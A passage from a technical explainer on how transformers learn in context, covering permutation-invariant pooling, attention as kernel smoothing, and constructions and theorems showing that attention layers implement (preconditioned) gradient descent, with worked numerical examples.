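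Wagstaff and colleagues tested the effect of width by training Deep Sets networks to predict the median of a set. The error fell as they widened the summary, until it levelled off at a critical width. This width grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set, as the theory suggests, but was smaller than $M$. They explain that the networks had learned to estimate the median for the training distributions, not to compute it exactly. However, *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) reports that networks with summaries wider than $M$ train more efficiently and give better results, so the theoretical minimum is not a reliable guide to the best width in practice.

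### A new summary for each query input

Neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018, are regression models of the Deep Sets type. The simplest version takes a plain mean of the encoded examples, as Wakayama and Suzuki's predictor does. These models tended to underfit and could make wrong predictions even for inputs that appeared in the context.

The width limit suggests one reason. The mean is the same for every query input, so a single vector has to describe the entire function. Suppose the inputs of $M$ examples are fixed and their labels can be any real numbers. A model that returns the right label at each of these inputs must keep all $M$ labels in its summary, and a continuous summary needs at least $M$ entries to do that.

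In 2019, Kim and colleagues added attention to neural processes, a change that Wagstaff and colleagues describe as a way to improve performance in practice. With attention, the model computes a new summary for each query input as a weighted average. If the query input matches one of the examples, that example can get nearly all the weight, so the summary doesn't need to keep the other examples' labels.

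### Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians had weighted examples in this way long before transformers. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, predicts a label by averaging the known labels, with more weight on nearby examples:

$$\hat f(x_q) = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x_q - x_j)}, \qquad K(r) = e^{-\|r\|^2 / 2h^2}.$$

The function $K$ is a Gaussian kernel, and its width $h$, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Take the examples $x = 0, 1, 2$ with labels $y = 0, 1, 4$, which lie on the curve $y = x^2$, and the query input 2. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the three kernel values are $e^{-8}$, $e^{-2}$ and 1, and the prediction is

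$$\frac{0.0003 \cdot 0 + 0.135 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4}{0.0003 + 0.135 + 1} \approx 3.64.$$

The right answer is 4. Other bandwidths give different answers:

| Bandwidth | Weights on $x = 0, 1, 2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 0.08, 0.35, 0.57 | 2.64 |
| Infinite (uniform mean) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |

The narrowest kernel does best here because the labels have no noise and one example matches the query input exactly. With noisy labels, the narrowest kernel would copy the noise of a single example, while a wider one would average some of it away. No bandwidth helps far outside the data, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest label. At query input 3, where the curve reaches 9, every prediction is below 4.

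To see the connection with softmax attention, expand the squared distance between a query vector and a key:

$$-\frac{\|q - k_i\|^2}{2h^2} = \frac{q^\top k_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|k_i\|^2}{2h^2} - \frac{\|q\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every example, so normalising the weights cancels it. If all keys have the same length, the middle term cancels too, leaving only the dot product. Softmax attention is then exactly the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel.

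When the keys differ in length, attention gives more weight to long keys than to near ones. Suppose the keys in our example are the inputs and the query input is 1. The kernel of bandwidth 0.5 predicts 1.21, close to the right answer of 1. Dot-product scores with the same scale put almost all the weight on $x = 2$, because its key is the longest, and predict 3.94. Wang and colleagues use this relationship to justify query-key normalisation, which stabilises the training of large language models.

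Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that, for queries and keys of length one, dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$, as standard attention does, corresponds to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$. For vectors with 64 entries, this is about 2.8, while two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart. No example can then have more than about 1.28 times the weight of any other, so attention is nearly uniform. To attend to a narrow neighbourhood, the model has to learn a larger scale for its scores.

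### Training sets the bandwidth

*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) investigates what scale training produces in a single softmax attention layer. The layer predicts a label as a weighted average of the labels in the context, with weights proportional to $e^{x_i^\top M x_q}$. Training adjusts only the matrix $M$, and larger entries in $M$ make the neighbourhood narrower.

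The best neighbourhood depends on how fast the labels change, which Collins and colleagues measure by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope of the function. On steep functions, distant examples are misleading, so the neighbourhood should be narrow. Noise favours a wider one, and more examples allow a narrower one because some of them will lie close to the query input. For two families of linear and piecewise linear functions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best $M$ behaves in this way. Its scale grows with

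$$\Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Pretraining thus sets the bandwidth according to the smoothness of the tasks.

Linear attention cannot adapt in this way, because multiplying $M$ by a constant multiplies every weight by the same constant. In our example with the query input 2, the linear weights on the three labels stay in the ratio 0 : 1 : 2 whatever the constant. Collins and colleagues prove that on the piecewise linear family, the error of linear attention is at least a constant times $L^2$, regardless of $M$ and the number of examples.

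Their experiments separate the effect of a function's steepness from that of its shape. They trained attention layers on linear, piecewise linear or cosine functions of five inputs, all with the same steepness, and tested each layer on all three families. Performance was similar for every pairing of training and test family. But when they trained layers on cosines ten times steeper or ten times shallower than the test cosines, performance fell sharply. Layers trained on linear functions as steep as the test cosines did better than these layers.

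The layer can also learn which input directions matter. In another experiment, the labels depended on only two directions in a ten-dimensional input space. Softmax attention learned to measure distance only along those two directions, while linear attention learned no meaningful structure.

All of this concerns a single layer, and a single round of smoothing has limits. With $n$ examples of a function of $d$ inputs, Collins and colleagues' upper bound on the error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, so for a function of five inputs, halving the bound takes 128 times as many examples. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer reached an error close to zero on linear functions of 20 inputs after 40 examples. Kernel smoothing could hardly do that, because few of 40 random points in 20 dimensions lie near the query input.

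### Doing without attention

If a fixed summary is enough for linear regression, a network could in principle learn it without attention. Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto (2024), in *DeepOSets*, built such a network. It encodes each example separately and averages the codes. A "branch" network turns the mean into coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_p$, a "trunk" network turns the query input into features $t_1, \dots, t_p$, and the prediction is

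$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j\, t_j + b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is a learned constant. A variant encodes every pair of examples instead of every single example, which lets the encoder compare examples before the averaging.

Chiu and colleagues trained these networks on linear regression without noise, then added noise to the labels at test time. For comparison, they used Garg and colleagues' transformer approach, in a model with 22 million weights. These are the mean squared errors with six examples:

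| Inputs | Noise variance | Transformer | DeepOSets | DeepOSets with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.075 | 1.642 | 0.522 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.502 | 1.609 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 2 | 31.7 | 4.36 | 6.84 |

With one input, plain averaging performs much better and takes much less compute. In a separate test with 13 examples, the averaging network, which had 72,000 weights, trained in 9 minutes and took 0.087 milliseconds per prediction, while the transformer took 3 hours and 7.11 milliseconds. Some of this advantage comes from pooling, because the network can compute the summary once and reuse it for every new query. But the transformer was also about 300 times larger, so the timings do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

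With five inputs and no noise, the error of the mean-pooled network is more than 20 times the transformer's. Chiu and colleagues describe the variant with pairs as similar to the transformer at low noise, but without noise its error is seven times the transformer's. They also present DeepOSets as more robust to noise, but with five inputs and the highest noise level, the mean-pooled network is barely better than always answering zero, which would give an average error of 5 on these tasks. The network's error hardly changes between noise variances of 0 and 0.2, which suggests that most of it comes from underfitting. The transformer does worse than answering zero at the highest noise level, probably because it learned from prompts without noise to fit the labels exactly.

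The width of the summary cannot explain the underfitting, because least squares with five inputs needs only 20 numbers and this network's summary had 800 entries. But the network still had to learn to multiply inputs together before the averaging and to solve a system of equations afterwards. Chiu and colleagues point to a known difficulty that branch-and-trunk networks have with high-dimensional problems.

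They also trained a network on polynomials of degree 1 to 10. On degree-7 polynomials with 30 noisy examples, its error was 0.08, compared with 1.68 for a classical method that fits polynomials and chooses the degree by cross-validation. However, the network had an advantage because the coefficients in its training data shrank exponentially with the degree, and the classical method didn't have this information.

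### Does the right summary lead to better predictions?

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a good summary improves prediction. In a standard transformer, the query input can attend to the examples, so the model can predict by comparing inputs, as a kernel smoother does, without working out the hidden task. Mittal and colleagues suspected that such shortcuts would generalise badly. They built an alternative in which one transformer compresses the context into a short vector and a separate network predicts the label from this vector and the query input. For linear regression, the vector should contain the hidden weights $w$.

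The comparison between the standard transformer and the bottleneck design covered regression, classification, pattern puzzles from intelligence tests, a game about combining potions, and data on the effects of switching off genes. On new tasks from the training distribution, both did well, and the standard transformer was usually slightly ahead. Further tests used query inputs with three times the usual spread for regression and classification, and combinations of hidden factors that had not occurred together in training for the other tasks. The bottleneck gave no significant benefit on these tests either.

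In most tasks, a linear readout could recover the hidden variables from the vector with high accuracy, so a wrong summary was not the cause. The exceptions were complex nonlinear regression and classification, where the hidden variables are hard to infer from the context. Adding a training loss that rewarded the correct hidden variables made almost no difference to the predictions.

Replacing the prediction network with the true formula greatly improved performance outside the training distribution on most of the tasks where Mittal and colleagues could try it, though not in nonlinear regression. For linear regression, using the formula means computing $w^\top x_q$ directly from the vector. The trained prediction networks had evidently learned rules that worked for familiar inputs but did not extend to others. A summary can therefore contain the right information without leading to better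 predictions. The summary did make the model easier to interpret, because changing the vector changed the predictions in the expected way, which Mittal and colleagues could not achieve with the standard transformer.

### Many rounds of pooling

A deep transformer pools again in every layer, so it does not have to fit everything into one sum. In *Transformers are Universal In-Context Learners*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2025) represent a context of $n$ tokens as a probability distribution $\mu$ that gives each token probability $1/n$, so that contexts of any length, even infinite ones, are the same kind of object. They show that if tokens come from a bounded region, deep transformers without a causal mask can approximate any continuous map $\Lambda(\mu, x)$ from a context and a token $x$ to an output. For each map and desired accuracy, a single transformer works for all contexts and tokens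 at once.

The same transformer works for any number of tokens. If tokens have $d$ entries and outputs have $d'$, it needs at most $d + 3d'$ entries per token and $d'$ attention heads, however accurate the output must be. If each token is an example with 20 inputs and a label, and the output is a single number, that is 24 entries and one head. This is consistent with the limit from Wagstaff and colleagues, which applies to exact answers from a single sum. The transformer only approximates, and it can use more layers where a single sum would need more width.

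The proof starts with the simplest attention heads, which act on one number per token. When the scale of the scores is zero, such a head outputs the mean of these numbers. The output's first derivative with respect to the scale at zero is their variance, and the higher derivatives there determine the higher moments. For any two different distributions, some choice of scale and direction therefore gives a head whose outputs differ. By the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, sums of products of such heads' outputs can approximate every continuous map. Finally, Furuya and colleagues build a deep transformer that computes these products one factor at a time.

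Continuity is a stronger condition here than it may seem. It means that changing a tiny share of the tokens can change the output only slightly. One large number among a million is a tiny share of the context, but it decides the maximum, so the theorem does not cover the maximum for contexts of unlimited length. (It does for any fixed number of tokens.)

A distribution also does not record the number of tokens, and the Bayes predictor for the coin depends on that number. Furuya and colleagues give the example of ridge regression, which they write with averages of $xx^\top$ and $yx$ and a fixed penalty. With these averages, the Bayes predictor would use a smaller penalty as the number of examples grows. One remedy is to add a single marker token to every context, because the total number of tokens can be calculated from the marker's share of them.

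For transformers with a causal mask, Furuya and colleagues prove a similar theorem under extra conditions, including a limit on how abruptly the distribution of tokens may change along the sequence. The theorem does not cover rotary position codes, a common type applied when the attention scores are computed.

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not bound the size of the layers between the attention steps. Furuya and colleagues caution that such results do not directly show what transformers can learn. Chiu and colleagues prove that their architecture, DeepOSets, can also approximate every continuous permutation-invariant learning method, yet the mean-pooled network they trained had an error of 1.64 on a five-input problem that least squares solves exactly.

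## How can pooling carry out gradient descent?

Furuya and colleagues' theorems guarantee that some transformer can approximate almost any rule for learning from a set, but they don't establish which rule a trained transformer uses. One candidate is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It starts from a guess at a model's weights, measures the error on the data, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here the model would be a small linear one, implicit in the transformer's activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

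For a linear model $w^\top x$, the average squared error over the examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

The gradient is a sum in which each example contributes its error times its input. The order of the terms does not matter, so gradient descent on the whole set of examples is permutation invariant, and each step pools the examples. We still need to find attention weights that produce these terms.

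### One attention layer as one step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write down such weights for a single layer of linear attention. An attention layer changes tokens, not the weights of a model, so they first restate the gradient step as a change to the labels. After the step, the error on example $i$ is

$$(w + \Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i).$$

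We would get the same error by keeping the old weights and lowering the label by $\Delta w^\top x_i$. The layer can change the label because it is part of the token.

Let each token join an input and its label, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and let $w_0$ be the starting weights of the linear model. For labels that are single numbers, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I.$$

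The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the pooled vector before the layer adds it to a token. With these matrices, the key of example $i$ is $(x_i, 0)$, and its value is $(0,\, w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$, which is the current error on that example. The query vector of token $j$ is $(x_j, 0)$, so the score between the two tokens is $x_i^\top x_j$. The layer adds

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ w_0^\top x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix} x_i^\top x_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\Delta w^\top x_j \end{pmatrix}$$

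to token $j$. The input stays as it was and the label becomes $y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$, as required.

The query input has no label, so its token starts as $(x_q,\, -w_0^\top x_q)$, with the negative of the initial prediction in the last slot. The same update changes that slot to $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_q$. Multiplying by −1 gives the linear model's prediction after one gradient step. When the starting weights are zero, the last slot starts at zero, as in the token format from the first section.

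The query input's token must not serve as a key or value, or it would add a term for an example that does not exist. If the starting weights are zero, excluding it makes no difference in the first layer, because its value is then zero. Different matrices can give the same output, since only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect it, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves it unchanged.

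### Two examples and a query

Take the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the query input 3 and a starting weight of 0. The function is $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6. The errors on the two examples are −2 and −4, and the gradient is

$$\frac{(-2)\cdot 1 + (-4)\cdot 2}{2} = -5.$$

A step of size 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and the prediction is $0.5 \cdot 3 = 1.5$.

In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are −2 and −4, and the query vector is 3. The scores are 3 and 6, so the layer adds

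$$\frac{0.1}{2}\big(3\cdot(-2) + 6\cdot(-4)\big) = -1.5$$

to the last slot of the query token. Changing the sign gives 1.5 again. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent moves the weight to 2, the layer adds −6, and both give the exact answer, 6.

Each step multiplies the error in the weight by $1 - 2.5\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and 2.5 is the average squared input. A step size of $1/2.5 = 0.4$ makes this factor zero, so a single step removes the error. If the step size is above 0.8, the error grows with every step.

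Garg and colleagues' simple baseline, the average of $y_i x_i$, is the result of one gradient descent step from zero with a step size of 1. That step was too large for the three examples in the first section, where a step size of 0.5 would have given the exact answer.

### Stacked layers as repeated steps

The layer updates the examples along with the query. With a step size of 0.1, the labels 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3, the residuals for a weight of 0.5. A second layer with the same matrices computes the gradient from these new labels and adds −1.125 to the query token, which brings the prediction to 2.625. This matches a second step of gradient descent, which moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.875. After ten layers, the prediction is 5.66. From the second layer on, the query token no longer has a zero in its last slot, so the rule against using it as a key or value starts to affect the result.

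Depth also makes up for something that a single linear attention layer leaves out. Write $A$ for the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $b$ for the average of $y_i x_i$, the two quantities that least squares needs. Starting from zero, the first two steps give

$$w_1 = \eta b, \qquad w_2 = 2\eta b - \eta^2 A b.$$

The first step uses only $b$, and the second also uses $A$. If $A$ has an inverse and the step size is small enough, further steps approach the least-squares solution $A^{-1}b$ without the layers having to compute the inverse directly.

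Gradient descent can be slow if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. A step multiplies the error along each principal direction of the data by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average squared input along that direction. If the values of $\lambda$ are 1 and 4, the best single step size is $\eta = 0.4$, which leaves 60% of the error in both directions after each step.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks of linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They traced the advantage to a correction for this uneven curvature, and they call the resulting algorithm GD++. While a layer updates the labels, it also changes the inputs, including the query input:

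$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top x_j).$$

The correction takes only two extra blocks in the matrices $W_V$ and $P$, and is itself a sum over the examples. If the sum has the value $\lambda$ along some direction, the correction changes it to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for instance, the values 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44. The next step can then leave 28% of the error in each direction, instead of 60%.

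### Do trained layers match the construction?

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions of ten inputs, with ten noiseless examples per prompt. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions on new tasks. After they corrected for the arbitrary scaling of the matrices, the trained weights also looked like the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged.

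The match also held outside the training distribution. With larger inputs, the trained layer's error grew in the same way as gradient descent's, because the step size was too large for both. Both also diverged when applied repeatedly. After von Oswald and colleagues scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

However, a single linear layer can only combine sums of products of two token entries, so the experiment could not have found an algorithm much more elaborate than a gradient step. One step from zero can also be described in other ways. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is equivalent to smoothing the labels with the kernel $x_i^\top x_q$, without normalising the weights. The descriptions differ only with several layers, where later layers work on labels that earlier ones have changed.

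In a two-layer model that used the same weights twice, the trained transformer behaved almost exactly like GD++ with one tuned step size and one tuned $\gamma$. Five layers with separate weights also matched GD++ closely and brought the loss near zero, but the comparison needed a separate step size and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The weight-averaging test no longer worked for this model, so the evidence for gradient descent in deeper stacks comes mainly from their predictions. (With softmax attention, one head did worse than a gradient step, and a second head closed much of the gap.)

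A further experiment brings the model closer to an ordinary transformer by adding a multilayer perceptron, the network that processes each token separately between attention layers. If the perceptron turns each input $x_i$ into features $m(x_i)$, the attention layer can take a gradient step for a linear model on those features. Such a linear model can represent a curved function of the original input. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the combined model on sine waves with random heights and phases, using ten points per prompt. Its predictions were very similar to those of a perceptron trained so that one gradient step on its output layer would fit each wave.

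The second experiment drops the assumption that each example is a single token. When inputs and labels alternate, as they would in text, an earlier layer has to combine each label with its input, and it needs position codes to match them. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one attention layer can do this copying. A two-layer model trained on alternating tokens reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took ten times as long to train. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The first layer appears to have done the copying and the second to have taken the gradient step. Order therefore matters within each example, but the examples can still form an unordered set.

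### A construction that takes one example at a time

In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) built gradient descent from simpler operations. It showed that a transformer layer can copy a block of numbers from one token to a later one, multiply two blocks, divide a block by a number, or apply a linear map. A fixed number of such layers, with perceptrons and softmax attention, can take one gradient step on one example, including a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Stacking more layers adds more steps.

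If a stack takes its steps one example at a time, the result can depend on their order. Suppose the second example above is $(2, 5)$ instead, so that no line through the origin fits both examples exactly. If the weight starts at zero and each example moves it by 0.1 times the error times the input, it ends at 1.12 when $(1, 2)$ comes first and 1.10 when $(2, 5)$ does. The predictions for the query input 3 are then 3.36 and 3.30. A step on the average loss gives the same answer for both orders. Showing that a transformer runs gradient descent therefore doesn't establish that it is permutation invariant, because gradient descent can pool the examples or take them in sequence.

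Processing examples one at a time can still give a result that doesn't depend on their order. Akyürek and colleagues' second construction handles ridge regression, which requires the inverse of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the exact new inverse each time an example is added. The final inverse is the same whatever order the examples come in, although the intermediate results differ.

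These constructions prove that suitable weights exist. To study trained models, Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions rather than looking for those exact weights. On noiseless linear functions of eight inputs, the squared difference between the predictions of a 16-layer transformer and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent, one pass through the examples in sequence, and averages over nearest neighbours all matched the transformer much less closely. When the labels were noisy, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that the Bayes predictor would use.

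The closest match also depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Because many algorithms converge to least squares, the match does not show how the deep models reach that solution.

Akyürek and colleagues used small auxiliary networks to decode quantities from a trained model's activations. On a problem with four inputs, they could decode the pooled sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which both of their constructions would compute them. Unlike the constructions, the model stored both quantities in a nonlinear form, so the results are better evidence for pooled intermediate sums than for either construction.

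### When is a gradient step the best a layer can do?

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explain why a single layer should end up with this algorithm. In their setting, the inputs $x_i$ and the hidden weights $w$ both come from standard Gaussian distributions, and the labels have noise with variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that every linear attention layer with the lowest possible expected loss predicts

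$$\hat{y} = \eta' \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q,$$

which is one step of gradient descent from zero on the total squared error.

The proof compares the layer with the Bayes predictor, which uses the ridge regression weights. The layer's prediction is linear in the query input, with some weight vector $u$. The expected loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between $u$ and the ridge regression weights. The layer cannot match these weights exactly, because they require a matrix inverse, so the best layer is the one that minimizes this average distance.

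Two symmetries of the data determine what that layer does. First, flipping the sign of every label flips the sign of the ridge weights but leaves $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i^2$ unchanged. These sums therefore can't help a single linear layer predict the ridge weights, so its prediction must have the form $B \sum_i y_i x_i$ for some matrix $B$. Second, a standard Gaussian distribution looks the same in every direction, so rotating all the inputs and $w$ together doesn't change the probabilities. The matrices that determine the best $B$ must therefore stay the same under every rotation, and only multiples of the identity do. The best $B$ is then also a multiple of the identity, and that multiple is the step size.

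For noiseless labels, we can work out this number and the error it leaves. With $n$ examples of $d$ inputs and the gradient of the average loss, the expected squared error of one step, as a share of the error from always answering zero, is

$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\Big(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\Big).$$

The share of error that remains is smallest at a step size of $\eta = n/(n+d+1)$, where it equals $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. In Garg and colleagues' setting, with $d = 20$ inputs and $n = 40$ examples, the best step size is about 0.66 and the remaining error is 34%. Their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.06% on the same scale. The optimal single layer therefore learns this task poorly, and the theorem about it cannot explain the deeper model's performance.

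Mahankali and colleagues extend the theorem to labels from random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights, as long as rotating or negating the functions leaves their distribution unchanged. The best layer still takes one gradient step for a linear model, because its architecture cannot use more complex structure. Finding gradient descent on a linear model inside a single layer is therefore no evidence that the training tasks were linear.

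### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Real inputs are rarely isotropic. Suppose that the first of two inputs has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and both true weights are 1. On a long prompt, the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to $(4, 1)$. A plain gradient step from zero multiplies both entries by the same number, so it cannot produce the true weights $(1, 1)$.

Preconditioned gradient descent solves this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, which can give each direction its own step size. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that the best single linear attention layer does this for Gaussian inputs with any covariance and standard Gaussian weights. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the step size for direction $i$ is

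$$\frac{1}{\big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\big)\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With many examples this approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which exactly compensates for the variance. With few examples, the second term in the denominator reduces every step size, and the effect is strongest in the directions with little variance, where the data are least informative. These are the weights that different rules would estimate from a long prompt in the example:

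| Rule | First weight (variance 4) | Second weight (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step, $\eta = 0.25$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Plain step, $\eta = 1$ | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Step sizes $1/\lambda_i$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best layer for prompts with 20 examples | 0.90 | 0.77 |

For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer changes only the label slots and has one free matrix. Any choice of matrices then amounts to preconditioned gradient descent, with one step per layer, and the theorems concern which preconditioners are best. When the model has two layers, the data are isotropic and the matrices are symmetric, a separate step size for each coordinate is enough to reach the lowest loss.

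For more layers, Ahn and colleagues prove only that the set of preconditioners proportional to the inverse covariance contains points where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. These points need not be minima, and the loss can have several such points. In their experiments, though, a three-layer model with five inputs started from random matrices and reached almost zero loss, and each layer's matrix approached the inverse covariance up to a constant factor. When they also let the layers change the inputs, training led to a generalised form of GD++, with small steps in the first layer and larger ones at the end.

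### Symmetry over examples and symmetry over directions

The theorems use two symmetries that are easy to confuse. One concerns the order of the examples, and the other concerns directions in the space of inputs. A preconditioned layer keeps the first and gives up the second. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top B \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big),$$

and shuffling the examples leaves this unchanged for every matrix $B$. Rotating all the inputs leaves it unchanged for every rotation only if $B$ is a multiple of the identity, when there are three or more inputs. (With two inputs, $B$ could also contain a rotation.)

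Suppose $B$ has the step sizes 0.25 and 1 from the example, the average of $y_i x_i$ is $(4, 1)$, and the query input is $(1, 1)$. The prediction is $0.25\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 1 = 2$. If we rotate every input by 90 degrees, including the query, the average becomes $(-1, 4)$ and the query becomes $(-1, 1)$. The prediction is then $0.25 + 4 = 4.25$, although the labels and the right answer are the same. A plain gradient step would give the same prediction before and after the rotation.

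Gradient descent that takes one example at a time has the opposite combination of symmetries if it starts from zero and uses a single step size. Rotating all the inputs does not change its predictions, but reordering the examples can. Together, the two cases show that neither symmetry implies the other.

The two symmetries also have different origins. In these models, the symmetry over examples comes from the architecture, so it holds before training and on every prompt. The symmetry over directions depends on the training data. The layer learns to treat all directions alike if the data have no preferred direction, and learns a preconditioner if they do. The pooling account needs only the symmetry over examples. Isotropy of the data, a much stronger assumption, explains why the pooled vector gets a single step size.

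In one case, a hidden rotation symmetry remains. Mahankali and colleagues study inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and hidden weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and find that the best layer uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ as its preconditioner, scaled by a single step size. This pairing of covariances is equivalent to an isotropic problem with stretched inputs, so undoing the stretch lets us apply the earlier theorem. Ahn and colleagues use the same pairing for their results on deeper models.

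### Does training reach the best layer?

Training might not find the best layer, even though one exists. The loss is not convex even for one layer, because the prediction depends on products of the layer's weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove convergence for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss over infinitely many prompts. This training adjusts the attention layer's weights and is separate from the gradient step that the layer then performs on the examples.

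Zhang and colleagues' proof requires a particular starting point. The value and projection matrices begin with a single small nonzero entry, which acts on the labels, and the key and query matrices begin with a small random block that acts only on the inputs. The blocks that could mix labels and inputs in other ways start at zero and stay there throughout training. From this starting point, the layer converges to the preconditioned step in Ahn and colleagues' formula. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work, although von Oswald and colleagues' experiments reached a similar solution from ordinary random weights.

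Zhang and colleagues show that the layer's error beyond that of the best linear predictor shrinks roughly as $1/m + 1/n^2$, where $m$ is the number of examples in the test prompt and $n$ is the number in each training prompt. Adding examples at test time reduces only the first term, so the error caused by short training prompts remains. For example, a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples with isotropic, 20-dimensional inputs learns a step size of 0.66. As the test prompt grows without limit, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches the true weights, but the layer still multiplies it by 0.66, so its error levels off at about 12% of the error from always predicting zero.

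### Inputs from a different distribution

The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the training inputs, not those in the current prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that on long prompts the layer still approaches the best linear predictor when the hidden weights are new or the labels are noisy or even nonlinear. The query input can also come from a different distribution, because the prediction is linear in it.

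If the examples' inputs are $c$ times as large as in training, the layer's prediction becomes $c^2$ times the right answer. In the worked case, doubling the inputs while keeping the function $y = 2x$ gives the examples $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$. The average of $y_i x_i$ rises from 5 to 20. With the step size of 0.4, which gave the right answer before, the prediction for the query input 3 is now 24 instead of 6. Least squares would still give 6, because it divides by the average squared input of the current prompt.

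Zhang and colleagues prove that varying the inputs during training does not fix this for a single linear layer, which still has to use one preconditioner for all prompts. If the variance in each direction is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best step size for long prompts is 1/3. The layer then recovers a weight correctly only when the variance in its direction is 3. At the average variance of 1, it returns a third of the correct weight.

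They repeated the experiment with GPT-2-style transformers on functions of 20 inputs. A model trained on isotropic inputs handled moderate changes in covariance but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied covariances helped, although the model was still less accurate than least squares at the largest scale. The deeper models are more flexible than a fixed preconditioned step but less robust than least squares, whose predictions they match on data like their training data.

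These models' error also rose suddenly on prompts longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the position codes are the cause, because training never adjusts the codes for positions beyond the training length. If so, the models were not treating their examples purely as a set.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

The results below all assume linear attention, one token per example and no position codes. They also either leave the query token out of the sum or keep it from affecting the sum. They differ in their assumptions about the data and in how much they prove.

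| Result | Layers | Inputs and hidden weights | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | Any number | Any | Weights for gradient descent exist |
| Mahankali and colleagues | One | Both isotropic | Every best layer takes one plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | One | Covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Every best layer takes one preconditioned step |
| Ahn and colleagues | One | Inputs with any covariance, isotropic weights | A best layer takes one preconditioned step |
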